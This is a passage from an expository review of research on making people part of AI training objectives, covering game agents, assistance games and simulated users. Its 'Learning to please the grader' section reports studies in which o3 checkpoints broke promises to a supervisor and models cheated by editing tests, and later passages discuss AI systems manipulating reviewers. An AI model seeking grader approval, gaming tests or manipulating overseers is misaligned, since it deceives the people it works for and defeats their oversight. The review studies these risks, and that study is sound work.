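The researchers ran the whole process ten times. To check fair play, they measured how long each final agent spent touching other cars or off the track, and set limits based on the worst of five Gran Turismo Sophy agents. All ten agents stayed within the limits, and three finished higher on average than Gran Turismo Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten stayed within the limits. Human feedback seems to have mattered, although it all came from one of the researchers, and the tests used one car on one track.

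Contact time is also a crude measure of sportsmanship. A car that is hit from behind gets the same contact time as the car that hit it, and blocking without contact isn't counted. Human judgement has limits too. When ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents, they agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model agreed with them almost as often, 74% of the time.

### Rewarding what a player gains

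A teammate can follow every rule and still spoil the game by doing everything itself. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this problem in Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. Each player could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight and add their own.

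The most popular goal was a high MVP ("most valuable player") score, the game's rating of a player's contribution. It got more votes than winning. The other top goals were taking part in more of the team's fights, having more highlight moments and collecting more resources. The researchers turned the four goals other than winning into a reward, computed from what the player achieved in the game.

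The first method added the player's reward to the agent's usual reward. This agent learned to follow its partner for the whole game, and its team won far less often. A player often achieves the rewarded goals without help, so an agent that stays nearby can get credit for things it did not cause.

The researchers' main method rewards the agent for *positive human gain*, the improvement over what the player would have achieved anyway. It has two stages. In the first, an agent trained only to win plays alongside a human model, and a network learns to predict how well the model will achieve its goals from each situation. This prediction is the baseline. In the second stage, the agent learns from the gain

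Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s)

where G is the player's total future reward, s is the situation, a is the agent's action, E means the expected value, and V₀(s) is the baseline. Suppose a player would collect 5 units of a resource with an ordinary teammate. If the agent clears the way and the player can expect 7, the gain is 2. If the agent just follows along and the player can still expect 5, the gain is 0.

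Subtracting the baseline lowers the score of every action in a situation equally, so it does not by itself change which action scores highest. The method therefore also filters out actions that bring no gain and compares the rest with the average gain from helpful actions. The agent keeps its original reward for winning, and it plays half its training games in teams without the human model so that it doesn't lose its ability to win.

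The same 30 people then each played 20 matches without knowing which kind of agent they had as teammates. Half of the people ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%.

| | Top 1%, ordinary agent | Top 1%, human-gain agent | Top 30%, ordinary agent | Top 30%, human-gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
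| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Players did better on all four of their own goals with the human-gain agent than with the ordinary agent, but won fewer matches. They also rated the human-gain agent higher for reasonable behaviour, helpfulness, gaming experience and overall preference. The weaker group did better on the four goals with the human-gain agent than the stronger group did with the ordinary one.

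Helping with personal goals probably makes the agent win slightly less often. The differences of 4 or 5 points in the top row could easily be chance if each person played ten matches with each agent, since every percentage would then come from 150 matches. But the agent also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated matches. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the loss by having the agent help with personal goals only when the team's chance of winning is above a set level.

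### Robots as opponents

An agent can also be enjoyable without any reward for enjoyment. Yang, Habibi and colleagues (2022), in *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction*, built a robot that fences with a bat. The person scores a point for every hundredth of a second that their bat stays in a target area, but loses 10 points at a time if the robot's bat touches it there. The robot tries to keep the score low. If the robot keeps its own bat in the target area for more than two seconds, the person gets 10 points.

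The robot learned in simulation by playing against another robot. Early in training it also received rewards that helped it learn to move, but the final stage used only the game score. The researchers limited how strongly the real robot could move so that it would not injure anyone.

Sixteen people each played 20 games against the trained fencing robot, and 14 agreed that the games were entertaining. In 93% of games, their peak heart rate was higher than when walking, although they had to keep their feet still. In a second study, ten people played both this robot and one that followed hand-written rules. They scored slightly less against the trained robot and improved about half as fast. Seven of the ten thought the trained robot was more intelligent, but the group answered most questions about the two robots similarly. The players' enjoyment may therefore have come more from fencing with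 a robot than from how it was trained.

Table-tennis robots have recently become much stronger. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that kept up rallies of up to 106 shots with people. Sony AI's robot, Ace, plays to win. According to Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players*, it won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 but could not beat professionals.

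Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace won matches against seven of eight professionals, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) counts eight wins against nine players, perhaps because one professional played on two dates. The matches followed official rules with a few exceptions for safety, such as not changing sides, and Ace served with one hand. Some matches were internal tests without outside umpires.

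Ace learned its strokes in simulation, but Sony AI added shots from real matches to the training, including matches with professionals. The human players thus supplied data, but the published description mentions no reward for their enjoyment. Hirano thought even top players could use Ace for practice, but said she could not play the usual "mind game" with it. She can exploit a person's discouragement or nerves, whereas Ace carries on after a mistake. This is one player's first impression, but it shows that an opponent can be useful for training while lacking something players value in a match.

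### Reaction speed and fairness

Part of Ace's advantage comes from its reaction speed. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives its delay between seeing and acting as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 0.4 metres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, during a player's. A person must therefore often predict a shot before the opponent hits it, while Ace can respond after seeing where the ball is going. But the top speed of Ace's racket is about that of an elite player's smash, and professionals put more spin on the ball. Matches with a delay of about 210 milliseconds added to Ace's reactions would show how much its wins depend on reacting faster.

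Video-game developers can impose such limits in software. Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts warn in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2019) that players may find an opponent with extremely fast reactions unfair rather than challenging. They distinguish an agent's skill (how efficiently it completes its task) from its style (how it engages with the game). An agent that plans poorly but reacts instantly could win about as often as a person and still have an inhuman style.

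Developers can limit how often an agent acts, how soon it reacts and how much it sees, and each limit affects fairness separately. Gran Turismo Sophy acted ten times per second. Wurman and colleagues argued that this gave it no particular advantage over professional players, and they found no substantial improvement at higher rates. But an agent that acts every tenth of a second may still respond to a change sooner than a person can. Sophy also received the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, including those behind it. Human drivers, however, could change gears and adjust their brakes during a race, which Sophy could not do.

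Even a slow, well-mannered opponent may be too strong to be fun. Human-like chess programs imitate players at a chosen level so that games stay close without the program having to lose on purpose.

### Measuring enjoyment badly

An agent rewarded for people's enjoyment may learn to let them win or to do whatever earns high ratings. Other measures have similar problems. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more engaged in rock-paper-scissors when a robot cheated, so a reward for engagement could teach a robot to cheat. In their own study, higher heart rates were associated with frustration and intimidation as well as motivation.

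Yang's team and Gao's used players' ratings only to evaluate the finished agents, not to train them, so the agents could not learn to please the people filling in the questionnaires. The fencing robot learned to keep people's scores down, so its training did not reward letting them win. In Honor of Kings, people gave higher ratings to the agent they won less often with, so easy wins cannot explain its popularity. Scores and ratings were only weakly related in Hanabi too.

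The human-gain agent could still raise a player's statistics without improving the game in a way the player would value. In one match, it left a monster so that its partner could collect the resource. The comparison was fairer because players did not know which agent they had, but some might value their achievements less if they knew a teammate had stepped aside.

Short studies can also miss boredom. Zhao and colleagues note that a very weak opponent may suit beginners but lose its appeal after a few matches. They consider measuring fun an unsolved problem and rely on game designers to play against agents before release and judge whether the experience is as intended. Designers can notice problems that don't show up in a score, but they may not enjoy the same things as players.

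Gao and colleagues asked players directly instead of relying on designers, but then gave the agent the same four goals for every player. A player who cared only about winning would probably have been slightly better off with the ordinary agent.

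## Making the person's own goal the objective

An *assistance game*, unlike the training of the human-gain agent in Honor of Kings, rewards the agent for achieving the goal of the particular person it is helping. The agent has to infer this goal from what the person does or says.

### One reward, known to one player

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game as a game between a person and an assistant who act in the same environment. It has these parts:

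- s, the state of the environment, which both players see
- a and b, the actions of the person and the assistant
- θ, the *reward parameter*, which describes the person's goal and which only the person sees
- R(s, a, b; θ), the reward, which is the same number for both players
- a probability distribution from which the game draws the starting state and θ
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

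The person chooses actions based on s and θ. The assistant chooses based on everything it has seen so far, but not on θ. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ at the second, and so on.

This is an unusual common-payoff game because only the person knows what earns reward, whereas in Overcooked both cooks know what a soup is worth. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although neither is rewarded directly for teaching or learning.

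*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an assistant can infer from a person's action depends on how that person would have acted with other goals. Suppose a person starts a house by placing a stone block. The block shows that the person wants a stone house if only people with that goal would place it, but it reveals little if people who want wooden houses also start with stone foundations. To interpret even one action, the assistant therefore needs a model of how people with different goals act.

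### When to ask and when to wait

Suppose the person wants either a stone roof or a wooden one, and the assistant puts the chance of stone at 60%. The right roof scores 10 points and the wrong one −10. Building a stone roof immediately scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Asking the person scores 9 if the question reveals the answer and we subtract 1 point for their time. Waiting to see whether they pick up stone or wood scores 8 if we subtract 2 points for the delay.

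If the assistant were 97% sure the person wanted stone, building at once would score 9.4 points on average, and the question would no longer be worth asking. Asking is also not worthwhile if mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose the person can point out a wrong roof and the assistant can replace it, losing 2 points in total. Even if the assistant is only 60% sure, building at once then scores an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points.

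A fixed bonus for good behaviour does not adapt in this way. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward for completing a task, with 0.05 added if all the agent's questions are easy to answer, 0.1 subtracted for each question that takes moderate effort, and 0.5 subtracted for each that takes a lot. These amounts are the same however much the answer matters. If the bonus is for high ratings, an agent can also earn it by convincing the person that the wrong roof is fine. Convincing them earns nothing in an assistance game, because the reward depends on θ and not on what the person says afterwards.

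### AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10^400 possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft that measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person has the plan of a house, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. Both can move, place blocks and break them. Each correct placement or break scores +1, and each incorrect one −1.

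The developers can compute this reward in training because they choose the goal. They pick a house from a collection, show it to a human model but not to the assistant, and score every action against it.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from rewards without looking ahead. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that an assistant rewarded this way might learn to stop the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

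AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero's combination of search and learning. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess to determine which position follows each move and who has won. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts the person's goal and next action, in addition to the usual policy **p** and value estimate v. It predicts the goal by giving a probability for each type of block at each location. The search uses these predictions to simulate the person and estimate rewards.

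The loss at each step has five terms, with weights w₁ to w₅:

l = w₁D(**π**‖**p**) + w₂(v − G)² − w₃ log q(θ) − w₄ log q(a) + w₅D(q‖q_old)

The first two terms train the policy and the value estimate as in AlphaZero, with G, the discounted reward from that step onwards, in place of the final result. The next two penalise the network for giving a low probability to the person's real goal, q(θ), or real action, q(a). The last term keeps the goal prediction close to q_old, the prediction the network made when it played the game. Without it, the network overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently.

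The table shows results on new houses, with a cloned human model in the person's place.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so extra computation during play does not explain its lead.

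### Choosing a human model and testing with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently. Three were trained to imitate five people, whom the researchers had recorded in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant. The last three combined those imitation models with piKL, the human-regularised search developed for Diplomacy. The table shows the most accurate model of each kind. Prediction error is lower when a model gave more probability to the actions people actually took when building alone.

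| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model was nearly as accurate and worked at close to human speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also tended to do best when paired with other human models, so the researchers trained their final assistant with a piKL model.

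They compared this assistant with two others that resemble common kinds of AI assistant. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted only when it was confident, much like software that autocompletes code. The other received further training on records of a human expert assisting. The piKL model needed 245 building actions alone, about 240 with either of these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

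In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the expert human 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the assistant that imitated an expert 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

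The study did not include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues thought RLHF would be hard to apply because people can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The task also suits the theory unusually well, because each participant had a definite house to build and θ stays fixed in an assistance game, whereas people often work out what they want as they go.

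### Language models and checkable results

Developers now train many language models with rewards that resemble AlphaZero's +1 and −1. A coding agent, for example, earns its reward if its program passes a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that the vast majority of agent training relies on such automatic checks, and that researchers rewrite or drop tasks that don't fit them. The person who wanted the program usually has no part in the training or the reward.

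In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well one such check matches people's judgement. They had 451 people play customers who needed help from an AI agent with flights or shopping. An automatic check then compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be the customers' mistakes, since they couldn't see the database. But their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

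### Simulated users in the training loop

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put a simulated user into training. Each conversation has a goal g, such as a document to write, that the simulated user knows and the assistant does not. Training works as follows:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply m to the conversation so far, h.
2. A second language model, which plays the user, continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. The researchers repeat this to sample several possible futures, f.
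3. A scoring function R* rates each whole conversation. It adds a score for achieving g and a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The reply's reward is the average of R*(h + m + f | g) over the sampled futures, and the assistant learns to prefer replies with higher rewards.

In one example, a user asked for code that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote code that also deleted common words, though the user had not asked for that. CollabLLM first asked which options the user wanted. A reward for the immediate reply favoured the code because it seemed more complete, but a reward that took the next two turns into account favoured the question.

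Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time, though some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10%. The engagement rating may contribute to these unnecessary requests, since it works like a fixed bonus that does not depend on g.

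*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has a language model make the kind of comparison in the roof example to avoid needless questions. Before each reply, the program lists possible goals, simulates the user's answers and corrections, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when the researchers let them reason for longer.

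### The simulator decides what the assistant learns

CollabLLM's simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of one assistant in the same way and changing only the simulator. One simulator was instructed to play a user, and another had learned to imitate the user's side of real conversations. As in an assistance game, the assistant did not have access to the user's goal, but the judges that supplied the reward did.

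In writing tasks with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. CollabLLM had also used a role-playing simulator and had improved real users' experience, but the two projects used different models and rewards, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differed.

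The same pattern appeared when the researchers swapped simulators, much as Overcooked researchers swap partners in cross-play:

| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-player | Score with the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Imitator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no clear improvement, but a larger imitator produced a better assistant. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the imitator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer matters more than the conversation.

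Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study shows how role-playing simulators differ from people. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. This makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made it less similar to them overall.

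Imitating human text is not always enough either. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models trained to act like users or people did no better than the best general models, partly because they had trouble following the task. Simulators also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in four countries, found that simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

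Newer simulators also model what users think. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. They also trained it to reproduce 13 habits of real users, such as gradually changing their requirements. Agents that practised with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulators than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. This is a stronger test than reusing the training partner, though it still used programs rather than people.

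In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had the simulated user privately rate each reply from 1 to 5 and used the ratings as the reward. This removed the need for a separate judge and cut the computation needed for reinforcement learning by more than half. However, the simulator had learned to rate from labels produced by another language model that read real conversations, not by the users themselves.

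### Learning to please the grader

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistance games could make language models less deceptive. If a judge knows the user's goal, an assistant that fools the simulated user into thinking the task is done still gets a low reward. But the assistant could learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency, called *reward-seeking*, in models trained by reinforcement learning.

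Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that aims to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which pleasing the grader and helping the user required different behaviour. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

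They applied this test to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

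Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
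|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. No comparison run used a different kind of reward, so the increase can't be attributed to outcome rewards in particular. A second experiment comes closer to showing a cause. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one coding evaluation, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without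 that training. For the other, it was 15 points compared with 2.

This evidence concerns rewards that imperfectly measure what people want. In Go, the rules that determine the reward also define winning, so a program can earn the reward only by winning. But code can pass a set of tests without doing what the user needs, and an answer can get a high score from a judge without helping the user, even when the judge knows the user's goal.

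## Should people be part of the objective at all?

Putting people into training takes extra work and can make a system weaker at its original task, so developers need a reason to do it. The case for inclusion has three premises:

1. These systems will act among people.
2. The best way to act among people differs from the best way to act among copies of oneself.
3. Adding people after training is too late or changes too little.

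*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research field, *Cooperative AI*, to help people and machines find ways to make each other better off. Self-driving cars show the abilities this requires. A car has to understand other road users, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and communicate with them, which includes interpreting a police officer's wave. It also has to make commitments that others believe, since a driver may open a gap only if they trust the car to move through it. Drivers as a group may also need institutions, such as congestion charges.

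### How common is pure conflict?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that researchers have spent too much time on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The simplest games have two players with two options each. If only each player's ranking of the outcomes matters, there are 144 such games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, two of the three can usually gain by cooperating. Even two opponents can both gain if one can pay the other. Suppose the last seat on a train is worth £20 to one passenger and £5 to another. If the first pays the second £10 for it, both do better than if the second had kept it.

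In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of citations of multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

Counting possible games does not show how often each kind occurs, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world. That belief is plausible for driving, trade and office work. The first premise is weaker for a system that proves theorems or designs a chip, because it may have no human partner or opponent while it works. People still use the result, as amateurs use KataGo's analysis, so the reward may need to reflect what they use it for.

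The second premise has good experimental support. In the Diplomacy tournament, DORA, which learned only from self-play, did far worse than the agents that learned from people. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who may inch forward at an intersection to claim their turn.

People don't need to be part of the objective when a program plays a two-player zero-sum game and needs only the guaranteed result. Even when people are part of the objective, developers don't necessarily need human data. Several Overcooked agents learned to work with strangers by practising with varied artificial partners. But a system can learn which side of the road people drive on in a particular country only from people or their records, however varied its artificial partners are.

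### Adding people later

Developers who reject the third premise can train for results first and adapt the system to people afterwards, as several projects have done successfully. Leela's developers turned a strong chess network into an odds specialist by having it play imitation humans. The human-aware agent in Overcooked also began with self-play in most layouts. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that developers might also improve teamwork by changing the software around a model or by steering the model while it runs.

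Adapting a trained system can weaken its ordinary play. The versions of Leela that Hamade and colleagues retrained as partners for Maia did badly against the original in ordinary chess. Adaptation also works best when developers know what to change. KataGo's developers could prepare it for known ring attacks but not for new ones. Including people earlier in training might not have helped KataGo, since learning from human games did not by itself remove the weakness.

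Dafoe and colleagues argue that earlier is better for a different reason. Cooperation depends on established vocabularies, norms and protocols, and widely used AI systems could lock in bad ones. Suppose two systems score 10 if both use convention A, 12 if both use the better convention B, and 0 if they differ. If 90% of systems already use A, a newcomer averages 9 with A and 1.2 with B. Switching to B raises a system's average score only once more than about 45% of the others use B, so a developer can't fix this by retraining one system. This is a reason to involve people before wide deployment, but not necessarily from the first day of training.

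### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes an economic argument about what AI is for. It contrasts *automation*, in which machines replace human labour, with *augmentation*, in which they let people do things they couldn't do before. When employers can't do without their workers, the workers can insist on a share of what they help produce and have some say in decisions. They lose that power if machines can replace them. The economy might still grow enormously, but people would depend on whoever controlled the machines and have too little power to change this. The paper calls this situation the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they can pass for human.

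Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies have too much incentive to automate. A researcher who copies a human ability knows in advance that the task is possible, and a manager who replaces a person with a machine on one task can easily measure the saving. Yet he argues that augmenting people has created more value in the long run than automating their work. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their time, they would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine.

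This argument supports some ways of including people and counts against others. Brynjolfsson objects to machines that imitate people, as a cloned human model does. He admires AlphaZero's "alien" chess and quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who attributes the program's strength to its not having learned from humans. A program trained by self-play can therefore augment people, as Go programs did when professionals learned from them. Brynjolfsson's concern is whether people end up more capable, which depends on the objective and on how people use the system.

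*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticises the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague and insufficiently tested, and blames economic incentives for the harm. Brynjolfsson, for example, counts Amazon as augmentation because it reinvented the bookshop instead of putting robots behind the tills. Customers gained far more choice, but a bookseller who lost trade to Amazon might call it replacement. Similarly, an assistant that halves the work of building a house may let a builder finish two houses or let an employer dismiss one builder in two, and no training reward can determine which will happen.

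### Testing the person and the system together

Developers tend to improve what they measure. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, therefore propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. According to the project's page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, such a test specifies who takes part, what the person and the system can see and do, and how to score the outcome. The score is

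Y = f(K, L)

where K is the amount of computation or text the system may use and L is the person's time in minutes. Setting L to zero gives the system's score alone, and setting K to zero gives the person's. Here are some invented scores for two systems:

| | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 80 | 82 |
| System B | 50 | 70 | 90 |

A ranks first on an ordinary benchmark, but B is the better choice for anyone who plans to work with it. If ten more minutes of the person's time raised B's joint score from 90 to 92, each extra minute would add 0.2 points on average.

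A stronger AI system can be a worse partner. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an AI system more accurate could make the team less effective, because people found the system harder to predict. Hamade and colleagues' programs were better partners for Maia than Leela was, though much weaker on their own.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep the existing tests for quick screening, then use simulated people during development and real people before release. They suggest starting with a benchmark of real software problems, which some participants would work on alone and others with an AI system. Researchers would then check whether participants solved more problems unaided than they had before, to distinguish a system that teaches people from one that only does the work for them.

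Tests with people cost more, and their results vary with the participants' skill, including their skill at using AI. According to the lab's page, its centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so there is little evidence yet that such tests would change how developers train their systems. Kulveit and colleagues warn that researchers should check that a teamwork score measures teamwork well before they optimise a system for it.

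### Human data and the bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a pattern that has recurred over 70 years. Researchers build their own understanding into a program, which improves it at first, but progress later slows and a rival method overtakes it by applying much more computation to search and learning. This happened in chess in 1997, when a program based on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in Go about 20 years later. Sutton says researchers should not build in simple ideas about space, objects or "multiple agents", which would seem to include ideas about how people play.

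In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument about built-in knowledge to human data. They predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent.

Building human knowledge into a system is different, however, from training it on human records. The mathematician Timothy Gowers led a group that tried to make computers prove theorems by first working out how people do it. Language models then succeeded without those insights, and Gowers writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that the group "had to swallow the bitter lesson". Those models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the group's experience gives little reason to avoid human data, though it does count against building in researchers' theories of human thought.

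Sutton wants agents to discover the world's complexity for themselves. People are part of that world, and a program that trains only with copies of itself cannot discover how people behave. Maia is consistent with Sutton's advice in this respect, because it learned how people play chess from millions of their games instead of following rules about typical mistakes.

Human data can still hold a system back, and for human-regularised play it is possible to calculate a limit on the loss. The method maximises u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ), the expected score minus the penalty for departing from the human policy τ. Suppose the best action is a*. Always playing a* would incur a penalty of λ × log(1/τ(a*)). The chosen policy must have a total at least as high, and its own penalty can't be negative. Its expected score therefore falls short of the best by at most

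λ × log(1/τ(a*))

If a win scored +1 and a loss −1, and the best move were as rare among people as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee (1 in 10,000), the penalty with λ = 0.01 would lower the expected score by at most 0.01 × 9.2 = 0.09, which is less than 5 percentage points of winning probability. With λ = 0.1, the loss could reach 46 points. These limits apply to a single decision, so losses can add up over a game, and there is no such limit if people never play the best move.

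A developer can therefore choose how tightly human data constrains a system. When the task is to do well among people, human data may improve performance, as it did in Diplomacy.

### Human models and manipulation

A system that can predict people may also be able to manipulate them. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, make this objection in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's transport network, which people then review. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may produce bad designs that look good to them.

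Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 87%. If the system learns to make bad designs more appealing, so that reviewers approve 80% of them, reviewers will approve more designs overall, but the share of those that are good will fall to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) = 63%.

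Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of a puzzle-solving program's reward, the program would try to fail at puzzles. The same mistake in an assistant that knows what a person wants could make it work against that person. They add that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn one into the other.

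Games give some support to this concern. Leela's odds networks set traps for people, and Cicero misled other players. Dafoe and colleagues, who want systems to understand people better, accept that the skills needed for cooperation overlap with those needed for coercion. Knowing what someone fears, for example, helps in making either a reassuring offer or a threat.

Leaving out human models creates problems too. Gran Turismo Sophy pushed other cars off the road without needing a detailed model of their drivers. AssistanceZero could not have worked out what house a person wanted without predicting how people build. Human oversight also makes it difficult to keep human models out, because people who regularly correct a system give it information about themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people. A transport network, for example,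 exists for its passengers.

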